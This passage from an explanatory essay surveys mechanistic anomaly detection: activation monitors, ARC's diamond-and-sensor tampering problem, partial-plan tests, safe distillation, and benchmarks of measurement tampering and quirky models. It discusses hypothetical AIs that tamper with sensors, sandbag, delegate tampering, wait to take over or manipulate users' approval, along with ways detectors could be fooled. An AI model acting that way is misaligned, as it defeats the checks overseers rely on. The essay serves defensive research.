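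A feature can also be active without the model using it. Hospital films usually have lettering on them, so a lettering feature might be active on every trusted film without affecting any score. *Attribution* methods try to measure a feature's effect on the output. A common estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient, which is how much the output would change per unit of change in the feature. Suppose the lettering feature has an activation of 5 on every film. If the gradient is 0 on the trusted films, its contribution is 0. If the gradient is 0.1 on a new film, because something later in the network now lets the signal through, the contribution is 0.5, even though the activation is the same.

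Developers can fit a Gaussian to these contributions just as they would to activations. The result is still an approximation, because a gradient only describes the effect of a small change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a different form of attribution, which estimates how much trusted examples, rather than parts of the network, contribute to an output.

The most ambitious of these methods is to look for a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that is enough to produce the behaviour. This is the closest to Jenner's map. Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing* tests a proposed circuit by replacing activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs. If the circuit is right, the output should hardly change.

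Suppose a circuit passes this test on the trusted films, and a new film gets a pneumonia score of 0.9. The detector keeps the circuit's activations and replaces all the others with activations from a random trusted film. If the score stays near 0.9, the circuit accounts for it. If it drops to 0.15, most of the score came from outside the circuit, and the detector flags the film. Full causal scrubbing also swaps activations inside the circuit, between inputs that should be equivalent if the researchers' hypothesis is correct.

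Finding a circuit is harder than testing one, because a network divided into just 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰, and an algorithm can try only a tiny fraction of them. Combining activations from two films may also put the network in a state that no real film would produce, so some of the drop in the score could be a side effect of the test.

### Monitors for narrow systems

Several years before Jenner made his argument, safety engineers had built a crude version of the unlabelled map for narrow systems, such as networks that recognise road signs or find the car in front.

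Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor to detect when a network's decision had no precedent in its training. After training a network, they ran the training images through it again. For each image it classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a late layer were on (above zero). In use, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class. If the network classifies a scooter as a car but the pattern never occurred with a car in training, the monitor warns the user.

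Exact matching is too strict because forty neurons have 2⁴⁰ possible on–off patterns, about a trillion, and the standard set of handwritten digits has only 60,000 training images. The engineers therefore accepted patterns that differed from a stored one in a few neurons. If up to two differences are allowed, each stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns.

They tested this on handwritten digits and German stop signs, using new images of the same kinds as the training images.

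| Task | Differences tolerated | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits. With exact matching, the monitor caught about 69% of these errors, but roughly nine in ten warnings were for digits the network had read correctly. When the monitor tolerated two differences, warnings became rare and it caught only about 16% of the errors. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, in which case the 54.54% figure would come from only eleven warnings, six of which were errors.

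Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning marks a pattern that really is new. The decision may still be right and the case in scope. All the images in this test belonged to the task, so the warnings on correctly classified ones were false alarms about scope.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) came closer to testing scope. They trained networks on some of the classes in four image datasets and then tested the networks on all the classes, so the classes left out of training were out of scope. Their monitor stores the lowest and highest value each neuron reached on correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box, and each class may have several. If a new image's activations fall outside every box for the predicted class, the monitor rejects the prediction. In that case, Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the network "has processed the input in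 an unusual way", which is very close to the later definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

The researchers could choose how many false warnings to accept by changing the size of the boxes. On the digits, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging each box by 9% removed all the false warnings. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to establish the normal ranges, so they enlarged its boxes by 10% from the start. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image.

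Unknown images sometimes landed inside a box, so the monitor did not reject them. A box ignores correlations. If *a* and *b* in the earlier example each range from −2 to 2 on trusted films, the box contains (1, −1) as well as (1, 1). Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which put limits on pairs of neurons and could exclude (1, −1). But watching four layers with ordinary boxes caught more unknown digits than watching one layer with octagons, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

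Later monitors have kept the same basic design. The monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also records what the network does when it is wrong, so it needs examples of failure. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that the methods generally don't specify which layer to watch.

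A developer who watches only one layer is in effect guessing what kind of excluded case will turn up. Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted images and close-ups of textures stood out most in the earlier layers, while some unfamiliar objects stood out most in the last one. Combining several layers avoids much of this guesswork, and it improved their detector's results on every collection they tested.

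Engineers are still developing such monitors for narrow systems, including the camera-guided aircraft landing system in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Running time and memory don't seem to be serious obstacles. The learned monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) takes 15 milliseconds per image and uses 5.2 megabytes.

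### Active features are not active mechanisms

All of these monitors, and most of the detectors based on sparse autoencoders, record activations. A mechanism is the computation that turns one set of activations into the next, and it depends on the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders describe the inputs and outputs of that computation. Finding out how the network turns the inputs into the outputs requires further analysis, which can take a lot of time and resources.

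The features may also be incomplete. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A map based on these features omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and an unusual mechanism could depend on the omitted part.

The list of features can also change with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. A detector that counts features never seen on trusted films might therefore flag a film after one training run and pass it after another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes this instability among the known problems, along with duplicate features and features that never activate. The survey also covers *transcoders*, which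 learn to predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features. Transcoders come closer to describing the computation, but their features still only approximate what the network does.

Even a good unlabelled detector may react to things its users don't care about. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tries to correct this in an image anomaly detector. The method breaks the detector's anomaly signal down into sparse features, and a language model that can read images labels each one as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. The method then amplifies the anomaly features and suppresses the distractors. Jenner leaves out labels because noticing something new doesn't require them, but this method needs them to decide which new things matter.

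## The objection: harmless novelty is flagged too

A detector may not need labels to pick out new cases, but many new cases are harmless, and without labels the detector has no obvious way to avoid flagging them. Christiano raised this problem himself in an appendix to ARC's 2022 proposal. He considered it much more severe than the false alarms that arise when a behaviour has very many small causes.

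### A clever defence resembles tampering

Christiano lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries but a clever defence stops them, or somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, so every diamond in it is safe because nobody tried to take it. The model may be able to work out how a defence would stop a robber, but neither that part of its computation nor the part that deals with tampering ever accounted for a safe diamond on the trusted set.

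Christiano believes a detector could probably distinguish a defence from tampering. But it could perhaps also distinguish a defence from an ordinary quiet hour, and the trusted set contains only quiet hours. The method may therefore "work too well", in his words, and treat the defence as just as suspicious as the tampering. Adjusting ε wouldn't help, because both have a share of about zero on the trusted set.

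Xu discussed the same difficulty with Filan. An AI that has only guarded an undisturbed diamond has never built a wall or manipulated a sensor. A naive detector would flag it for doing either, so the AI could do hardly anything about a robber. Filan said he didn't see how to catch the bad behaviour without ruling out a lot of good behaviour, and Xu called this "in some sense, the heart of the issue".

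How much this matters depends on how often people want a system to do something new. In the comments on ARC's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that the important cases typically involve novelty. If a new drug cures a cancer that nobody could cure before, there are no earlier cures to show what the "normal reason" would be. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but needn't stay healthy for the normal reason. This allows novelty in only one part of the causal chain, so someone or something has to decide where that part ends. Christiano had a possible strategy for deciding this but wasn't especially confident in it.

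A former ARC researcher is more worried and illustrates the problem with nanobots, which never appear in the trusted set. A robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The researcher doubts that anyone could draw a boundary that counts this case as normal and tampering as anomalous. ARC's own account of the normal reason also suggests that this would be difficult. The image of a diamond usually stays the same because nothing moves the diamond, but here the robber's nanobots move it and the battle happens to put it back. ARC's perfect replica doesn't fit the normal reason either, because there too the diamond is moved.

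People at ARC agreed that a detector relying only on examples would probably flag some harmless cases like this. The former researcher expected constant false alarms, set off by something as minor as a robber using a slightly different drilling machine, while colleagues expected that it would take something more outlandish. The researcher wasn't sure they really disagreed, since nobody had a working algorithm to make predictions about.

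Detectors that already work may have the same weakness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their detector's success by noting that some changes to a network's weights barely affect its normal behaviour but strongly affect its outputs for anomalous inputs. Changes to the weights that serve only a backdoor fit this description, because those weights do nothing on ordinary inputs. Changes to the weights behind a useful skill that the trusted inputs never required would fit it too. For example, if a chest model can recognise a rare disease that no trusted film shows, the weights responsible would presumably look just as inactive.

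*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of such detectors on language models, notes that backdoor detection typically assumes the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern, while anomaly detection avoids assumptions about how bad behaviour arises. Without such assumptions, the detector has no basis for exempting a new drill or a new scanner.

### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether a new scanner introduces a new mechanism depends on how finely one describes the model's computation. Suppose all the trusted films come from one scanner, and the model then gives a pneumonia score of 0.9 to three new films: one from the same scanner, one from a new scanner, and one of a shoulder, which it scored from the edges of bones.

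| Description | Trusted films score high because… | Old scanner | New scanner | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | these activations, at exactly these values, add up to a high score | New | New | New |
| Middle | features that respond to cloudy patches in the lung raise the score | Usual | Usual | New |
| Coarse | the network applies what it learned in training | Usual | Usual | Usual |

The detector flags every film under the fine description, because each film then has its own mechanism, and flags none under the coarse one. The middle row gives the results a hospital would want, but many other descriptions would fit between the top and bottom rows.

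Suppose the new scanner produces grainy films, and the network has a few features that cancel out grain. These features were never active on the trusted films because the old scanner's films have no grain. The mechanism behind the new film's score counts as new if we list every feature that affects the score, but as usual if we group grain removal with reading the lungs.

The second description seems more sensible, but the lung features and the lettering could just as easily be grouped under "The score is high because of things in the film that go with pneumonia." In Zech and colleagues' data, a Mount Sinai marker did go with pneumonia. Developers accept grain removal and reject lettering because they want the software to find disease in the lungs, including at hospitals where the markers mean something else. They know this from the purpose of the task, and examining the activations wouldn't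 reveal it.

For the AI systems ARC has in mind, describing their reasoning too coarsely would be dangerous. Filan gave the example of a person learning chess, whose reasoning is the same as before if described broadly enough. But at that level, he said, an AI that always waits until it can take over is also doing the same thing as before when it takes over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

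Developers could try to settle the right level of detail without relying on the purpose, by setting some trusted films aside and rejecting any description so fine that it flags them. This would eliminate the top row of the table, but the bottom row would pass easily. If every trusted film comes from one scanner, the films set aside also can't show whether a change of scanner matters. Including several scanners would help, but developers who do so have already decided that the scanner shouldn't matter.

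A preference for simple explanations looks more promising. A short rule for addition covers numbers of any size, while a table of all the sums in the training data is longer and covers only those sums. So this preference gives the answer Xu wants for an AI that adds unfamiliar numbers. Taken too far, though, it favours explanations that leave out exceptions. *MAD Agenda*, a researcher's working notes, considers an AI that usually behaves well because it is waiting to do harm. "It normally acts normally" is a simpler explanation of its behaviour than one that mentions the exceptions, but a worse one. A detector has to balance simplicity against accuracy, and the notes leave open how.

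The network's own structure might also supply a level. A network can't have a separate procedure for every possible input, so it must reuse procedures, and a detector could take those as its units. Xu hopes mechanisms will turn out to be something like this. That would rule out both extremes, but the divisions inside a network might not match the ones its users care about. In Christiano's example, the model may well represent a quiet hour and a foiled robbery separately, which would explain why the detector can distinguish them and raises a false alarm.

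*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) instead uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to distinguish measurement errors from changes in the process that produces the data. (Its "mechanistic anomalies" are changes in that process, not in a network's internal computation.) Applied to X-rays, this would separate a new scanner, which affects the measurement, from a new disease, which affects the patient. But the distinction doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The New York emergency department that stored its films with inverted colours had also changed only the measurement. The method would also need a causal graph of how X-rays are produced, which is a small model of the world outside the network.

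Jenner and his collaborators hope that a standard set of example problems will partly make up for the lack of an agreed definition. For now, researchers rely on their intuitions, which differ. Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat the detection of out-of-distribution images as preliminary evidence that their method generalises beyond backdoors. *MAD Agenda* assumes that many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from the training data, and calls flagging a lot of behaviour "not an okay solution". Flagging a film from a new scanner could therefore be a success by the first standard and a failure by the second.

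### Handing the case to a person

False alarms are a much smaller problem if they do little harm. When a film from the new scanner triggers a flag, the software can withhold its score and leave the film to a radiologist, who would have read it without the software. The hospital loses some of the time or money it hoped to save, but the patient is generally no worse off.

Xu and Jenner distinguish two versions of the detection problem. In the easier version, the trusted set is broad and new cases come from roughly the same population. Flagging everything unfamiliar may then be fine, provided, as Xu told Filan, that the system doesn't have to do things people can't understand and that people can take their time over anything abnormal. In the harder version, the detector must separate good novelty from bad without human help.

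The diamond in the vault is an example of the harder version, because the owner needs a detector that still works when robbers try something new. Christiano says in ARC's proposal that for other uses, such as catching deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and have people oversee them.

Many restricted tasks should fall under the easier version. A model that reads chest films doesn't have to invent a cure or outwit a robber, so it has little need for new mechanisms. The alarm about the new scanner is also arguably justified, because the developers tested the model on films from the old scanner and don't know whether the features for cancelling grain work properly until somebody checks. A change that looks trivial can have wide effects. Filan mentioned Bing's Sydney chatbot, which got into fights with users who insisted that the year was 2023, something no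 user had told it in training. A cautious hospital might therefore treat the new scanner as out of scope until somebody has tested the model on it. The detector would then have to flag cases that differ from what people have checked, without determining whether they are harmful.

The radiologist still supplies knowledge that the detector lacks, but judging one film is far easier than describing in advance every film that might be wrong. The designer avoids having to list every exclusion, as long as someone competent is available to judge the strange cases.

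### When handing over fails

This arrangement works less well as novelty becomes more common. On the day the new scanner arrives, every film might trigger a flag, and the hospital would have paid for software it can't use. The obvious remedy is Xu's whitelist, where a radiologist confirms the first few scores and the hospital approves the mechanism behind them. But each entry must describe that mechanism at the right level of detail. An entry that records the first film's exact activations will never match a second film, while one that allows any feature outside the usual map to affect the score will also approve scores affected by lettering and shoulder joints. The hospital could instead add a few hundred checked films to the trusted set and refit the detector, but then the statistical method determines how far the approval extends, with no guarantee that the detector will accept grain and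 still reject lettering.

Review may also be too slow. In a queue ordered by the model's scores, a flagged film has no obvious place. Putting it at the front delays patients whose films the model scored as urgent, and putting it at the back could delay someone just as ill. With a camera-guided landing system, people have even less time to consider a flag. Switching a system off isn't always safe either. ARC warns that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations, and *MAD Agenda* raises the same concern about an AI that people rely on for something important. Xu gives the extreme example of a meteor heading for Earth, where people would want the AI to try something it has never done before.

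Sometimes the reviewer can't judge the case. A radiologist can diagnose a film without knowing how the model scored it, which is enough for that patient but not for deciding whether to whitelist the mechanism. Suppose a film from Mount Sinai scores 0.9 because of its marker, and the patient does have pneumonia. The radiologist agrees with the score, so the hospital approves a mechanism that reads lettering. To avoid this, the reviewer has to find out what the unusual mechanism was. Jenner and his collaborators note that many detectors can identify which part of the activations triggered the flag, and suggest using interpretability to decide whether the anomaly was bad. People would then need labels after all, but only for the mechanisms that turn up.

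The owner of the diamond may have no such option. If the AI proposes a plan that nobody understands and the detector flags it, people may be unable to tell whether the plan would protect the diamond or only make it look safe. In ARC's proposal, Christiano accepts that people may be unable to supervise some flagged cases adequately and would then need another safeguard.

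## Attempts to separate harmless from harmful novelty

When nobody can judge a flagged case, the detector itself has to distinguish a clever defence from tampering. ARC has considered three ways to do this: adding a second sensor, checking what the sensors would show if only part of a plan went ahead, and comparing the model with a slower one that people already trust.

### Two sensors with a common cause

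Christiano doesn't think the problem can be fixed with a single camera. A good picture results from a chain of events in which nobody breaks in, the diamond therefore stays put, and light from it reaches the lens. A detector that models only the usual cause of the picture can't identify which of these events the owner cares about. Adding a pressure plate under the diamond narrows the possibilities. ARC proposes tracing the camera image and the plate reading back to the point where their causal histories meet, which should be "the diamond is safe".

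| What happens | Why the camera looks right | Why the plate looks right | Where the reasons meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | The diamond is safe | The diamond is safe | At the diamond |
| A clever defence stops a robber | The diamond is safe | The diamond is safe | At the diamond |
| A robber takes it and hides the theft | The robber tampered with the camera | The robber tampered with the plate | Only at the robber |

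The robber is also a common cause, so the detector must have a way to accept the diamond but not the robber. It applies a modified ε rule to the trusted set, where the effect to explain is now the agreement between the two sensors. Suppose their covariance on the trusted set is 0.09, with 0.0899 due to the diamond and 0.0001 due to the slight chance of tampering. At ε = 1%, a plausibly good explanation must include the diamond as a reason for the agreement but can leave out the robber.

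This alone wouldn't help the clever defence, because the explanation could drop that too. ARC therefore also requires the explanation to account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately on the new case. Among the explanations that do this, the detector looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors, and flags the case if that explanation covers too little of it.

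Suppose a clever defence has stopped a robber. The defence affects the camera only by keeping the diamond in place, so any explanation of the camera reading has to include "the defence kept the diamond safe". The explanation already has to include "the sensors agree because both depend on the diamond", or it would explain almost none of the agreement on the trusted set. Together, these two parts explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so the detector does not flag it.

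If the robber has tampered with both the camera and the plate, the explanation has to include both acts. But it can leave out the link between them, that one robber did both, since that link explained almost nothing on the trusted set. The sensors' agreement then looks like a coincidence, and the detector flags the case.

The condition also makes Christiano's answer about the new cancer drug more precise. The drug acts before the point where the evidence of the patient's health comes together, so the condition allows the patient to be healthy for a new reason, but it still requires the camera and a blood test to detect that health in the usual way.

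### Fakes and shared shortcuts

An anomaly detector might miss a good fake. ARC suggests testing detectors in a small simulated world where a robot can push a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. Cameras record the colour of the object in front of them, and a pressure plate measures the weight on top of it. If the robot puts one rock in front of the cameras and another on the plate, the readings no longer depend on a single object, so the detector should flag the case. But if one rock has both the colour and the weight of the diamond, the robot can put that rock on the plate instead. Both readings then depend on a single object, as they normally do, and the swap happened earlier, as part of how that object got there. A rule that accepts new reasons for the diamond to be there would seem to accept the swap as well.

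In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar raised a related worry that the model's explanation might rely on a strange concept that resembles "the same diamond" on the trusted set but differs from it later. Christiano replied that he couldn't find a concrete example and tentatively believed there were none. However, he was defending the original ε rule, which doesn't have to allow for new reasons for the object's presence.

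More sensors would help, since a rock with the right colour and weight may have the wrong hardness. Christiano points out that the real world offers far richer relationships than two sensors do. But to know when they have enough sensors, the designers have to think about which fakes could produce the right readings on all of them. That is easier than listing every way to rob a vault, but it still requires knowledge of the excluded cases.

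A hospital could try the same thing with a model that predicts both a radiologist's reading of a chest film and the result of a laboratory test for pneumonia. The common cause should be the disease, but in Zech and colleagues' data it could also be the hospital, since 34.2% of films from one site showed pneumonia and 1.2% of films from another. Suppose the trusted set has equal numbers of films from each site, and the model predicts both results from the hospital's marker alone. Each prediction is then 0.165 above or below the average, and their covariance is 0.165², or about 0.027. If the model used the marker this way on trusted films, the marker would be a normal reason for the results to agree, so a second sensor removes a bad common cause only if that cause was rare in the trusted set.

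The new scanner doesn't meet the condition either. The condition covers only novelty that arises before the two histories meet, and the scanner changes how the disease appears on the film, which happens after that point.

ARC mostly set the method aside in 2022, until it knew more about how explanations work. The method looked plausible for the simple explanations ARC was using at the time.

### Experiments with several measurements

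Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) tested the idea of several sensors without waiting for a theory of explanations. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four text datasets, each with several measurements of one hidden fact. In one dataset, a short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber change the vault's contents or its code. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. The robber might take the diamond while a rock of the same hardness remains and altered code reports a diamond's shine and description.

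A language model learned to predict the measurements from the program. When all three measurements looked right, the detector had to tell whether this was because the diamond was there or because tampering had hidden its absence. It had a trusted set without tampering and a larger untrusted set, with no labels showing where tampering had succeeded.

One technique, *exclusion fine-tuning*, trains the model on all the data to predict each measurement. It also trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will look right together, using the trusted set but only part of the untrusted one. The researchers hoped this would keep the model from basing the joint prediction on signs of tampering with individual measurements, while still letting it use the diamond's presence. The other technique trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise cases where the measurements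 disagree, on the theory that somebody tampered with them and only partly succeeded. It then looks for the same signs in cases where the measurements agree.

Both techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On stories about AIs with profit targets, the search for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. The search also beat the simple baselines on a dataset about properties of texts. Neither technique beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, where the task was to tell correct functions from incorrect ones that happened to pass their tests.

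The two later datasets contain no cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence behind, and Roger and colleagues suggest this may be why the techniques struggled. But the models were also worse at predicting the measurements, with AUROCs of 0.84 for the texts and 0.77 for the functions, against 0.97 for the diamond programs. The experiments can't show which mattered more. They also used fixed data, so no AI was trying to evade the detector.

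Both techniques needed examples from outside the trusted set. The diamond data had 20,000 untrusted programs for training and 5,000 trusted ones. The techniques didn't need labels for the tampering, but they did need data in which some of the tampering had failed. ARC's proposal would need only the trusted set and the new case.

### Removing part of a plan

A detector might create failed attempts at tampering, rather than collect them, by carrying out only part of an AI's plan. Half-finished tampering tends to leave sensor readings that contradict each other. If an AI plans to fool two cameras and only half the plan is carried out, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Half of an honest plan may also fail, perhaps because the AI never locks the door and a robber gets in, but then both cameras show the same empty vault.

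The procedure needs a predictor that takes a situation and a plan and predicts what the sensors will show. The detector runs the predictor repeatedly, removing different steps from the plan each time. If the predicted sensor readings for any partial plan contradict each other, the detector treats the full plan as tampering. A defence that nobody has seen before should pass, because the test depends on how the plan fails when steps are missing, not on how familiar the plan is.

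The former ARC researcher who doubted that a detector could accept the nanobot battle thinks this is a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but nobody has worked out a method. If the plan were in English, one could delete half the sentences, but ARC imagines a plan in an internal language that people can't read, where it isn't obvious what counts as a step. One could still delete pieces at random or add noise to the model's activations, which some researchers call "getting the AI drunk". The former researcher considers such experiments very promising but doesn't see how they follow from ARC's work on explanations. The idea seemed to have been added after the original proposal ran into trouble with harmless novelty.

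Checking every partial plan would also take too long. A plan with 30 steps has 2³⁰ subsets of steps, or about a billion. This worries the former researcher less, because an efficient search may be enough, as it seems to be in simple cases. Suppose one step fools the camera, another fools the plate, and the robber takes the diamond regardless. If the detector keeps or drops each step at random, half the time it keeps exactly one of these two steps, and the sensors disagree. Ten independent attempts would all miss the tampering about once in a thousand times. The search becomes harder if the plan has backups, so that the sensors disagree only when several particular steps are missing at once.

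Delegation is a more serious difficulty. If the AI hires people to tamper with all the sensors, the hiring may be a single step that determines whether all of the sensors show the diamond or none do. Building another AI to do the tampering has the same effect.

One could instead remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works, rather than parts of the plan. The explanation might include "the hired people will tamper with the camera" and "the hired people will tamper with the plate", and removing one of these would expose the contradiction. But the explanation could also be only that the hired people are competent and want the sensors to show a diamond, which leaves nothing to split. People explain much of the world this way. A shopper expects food on the shelves because the staff are paid to put it there, without knowing how it arrives. It is also unclear what would happen if part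 of an honest plan's explanation were removed. The plan may work partly because gravity is constant, and the former researcher doesn't know whether the predicted sensor readings would still agree without that fact. Christiano accepts that if a plan delegated to another AI, people would be uncertain whether the new AI was aligned, and says that ARC doesn't promise otherwise in its agenda.

The method also fails when the robber tampers with the sensors. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond and defends every camera against a robber who wants to make the vault look undisturbed. If the detector removes the steps that defend one camera, the robber can alter that camera's picture while the others show what really happened. If the sensors then contradict each other, the detector flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it. Roger and colleagues avoided a related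 difficulty in their test by leaving out programs where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked right even without the diamond. Such programs made up half of those they generated.

Even without these problems, the predictor has to make sensible predictions about plans that nobody would carry out. A plan with random steps missing may be unlike anything in the predictor's training, and the predictor's outputs might contradict each other simply because they are wrong.

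It is hard to see how a hospital could use the idea. A chest film isn't a plan, though one could erase parts of it. Suppose a model scores a frontal and a side view of the same patient. Erasing a text marker from the frontal view might lower that view's score and leave the side view's unchanged, which would suggest that the frontal score came from the marker. But erasing a real cloudy patch from the frontal view could have the same effect. To get a consistent result, one would have to imagine the patient without the disease and work out how both views would change, which requires a model of how the disease appears on film.

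### A slow trusted model as the standard

ARC has also considered using a trusted model to define anomalies, which avoids having to decide which reasons are normal. In *safe distillation*, developers have a trusted but very slow model *T* and train a faster model *U* to solve the same tasks. They worry that *U* may behave well during training but harmfully once it is in use. An anomaly is any case where *U* acts differently from how *T* would.

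This standard makes the question well defined. Developers no longer have to decide whether a battle between nanobots keeps the diamond safe for the normal reason, or how finely to describe a mechanism. The battle is acceptable if *T* would have chosen the same defence, and a film from a new scanner is acceptable if *T* would give it the same score. But a film that *U* scored from its marker would also pass whenever the score happened to match, because the standard compares answers rather than mechanisms.

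Running *T* on every case would find all the anomalies but defeat the purpose of having *U*. The detector therefore has to predict a disagreement in about the time that *U* takes to answer. This may be possible because *U* has learned to solve the same problems, so if it deliberately gives a bad answer, the good one may still be present in its computation. This reasoning doesn't apply to things *U* never learned. For example, *T* might recognise a shoulder film and refuse to score it, while nothing in *U* would predict the refusal.

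It is much less clear how having *T* helps build the detector. The former researcher recalls a vague plan to match parts of *U* with parts of *T* that play the same role, then use those parts to predict what *T* would answer. Chess shows why this might be impossible. Let *T* be an exhaustive search, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes that each player picks the best move. If every position allowed 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead would mean checking 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. Let *U* be a neural network that picks a strong move quickly. The two often choose the same move, and the detector should notice if *U* begins to lose on purpose. But the former researcher can't imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which parts of the search.

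More realistic pairs of models may be no easier to match. *U* might answer in a single pass through its network, while *T* writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web or consults people. An explanation of why they usually agree would have to cover how those tools work and what is on the web. The former researcher concludes that a trusted model makes the problem clearer but not much easier, and that developers would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples.

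Developers could use *T* more modestly, to review flagged cases as a radiologist would. Suppose *T* takes 100 times as much compute to run as *U*, and a sensitive detector flags 15% of cases. Ignoring the detector's own compute, each case would take on average 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 16 times as much compute as running *U* alone, compared with 101 times if *T* checked every case. Harmless novelty would waste compute but wouldn't stop the system from working. Developers wouldn't need to match parts, although *T* would never see the cases that the detector missed.

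ARC's current plan still calls for something like *T*. Its research overview lists a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and which can be slow and impractical. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this recently and considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. He doesn't expect a concise set of rules to be enough, and mentions deferring to what users would later judge to be good. The AI would then have to improve the world by that judgment without manipulating the users into approving of its actions. This is close to the original problem of telling a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one.

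### What the designer has to supply instead

None of the three methods needs a list of excluded cases, but each needs something else in its place.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Where knowledge of excluded cases comes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | Redundant sensors, and a trusted set where bad common causes are rare | Choosing sensors that no single fake can satisfy | A good enough fake may pass |
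| Partial plans | A predictor that can say what would happen if parts of a plan were missing | The predictor has to know how tampering fails | It misses delegated tampering and flags some honest defences |
| Slow trusted model | A judge that people trust on unfamiliar cases | The judge has to recognise them | Nobody knows how to predict its verdict quickly |

The slow judge needs the most knowledge, since it has to answer correctly on cases its designers never thought of. Many narrow tasks already have such a judge, like the radiologists in a hospital. The owner of the diamond may have plenty of sensors but nobody who can tell whether an unfamiliar plan is safe, so the two-sensor method still looks the most useful for that problem if ARC can make it work.

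## Do the detectors respond to mechanisms or to inputs?

All these plans assume that a detector can respond to how a model produced its output. But a model usually switches mechanisms because something in the input has changed, so a detector might catch the anomalies by responding only to the change in input. It would then be an ordinary input detector, with the same false alarms. To test this, researchers need a model with two known ways of answering the same question.

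### Alice, Bob and the name shortcut

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, made such models, which it calls "quirky", by training them on questions about two characters. The model should answer as accurately as it can if a prompt mentions Alice, and follow a rule that is only sometimes right if it mentions Bob. One question in *Quirky Models and Datasets*, a public collection, asks whether Alice thinks that Leiria, a Portuguese city, has more than 30,000 inhabitants. The model should say yes for Alice and no for Bob. When the same question is about Richmond, it should say yes for both.

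Alice's questions stand in for in-scope cases, and Bob's rule is the anomalous mechanism. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, then has to pick out Bob's questions from a mixture of hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.94 for simple detectors, with nearly perfect scores on most datasets where the model had clearly learned to treat the two characters differently.

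Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so the detectors could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing, even though they had never seen a prompt about Bob. They could do this without examining the text directly, because a model's activations carry information about the words in the prompt.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder to use by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, while the test prompts used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would now flag the whole test set and get an AUROC of 0.5.

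Detection scores mostly fell with the extra names. With the Mahalanobis distance on one model's activations, scores improved only on modular addition and often fell a lot on the other datasets. Scores also fell for the original method, which used *probes*, small classifiers that predict the model's answer from its activations. This was more surprising, because EleutherAI had expected a good probe to ignore the name. At least some of the earlier success probably came from recognising "Alice".

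The extra names don't completely remove the shortcut. The model still has to use the name to select a rule, so it probably represents "this is a Bob-like name" internally. A detector could respond to that representation without picking up anything about how the model answers the question.

### Easy arithmetic and uneven results elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each dataset. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of the dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. The detectors therefore had to flag Bob's rule without flagging questions just because they were harder or used new names.

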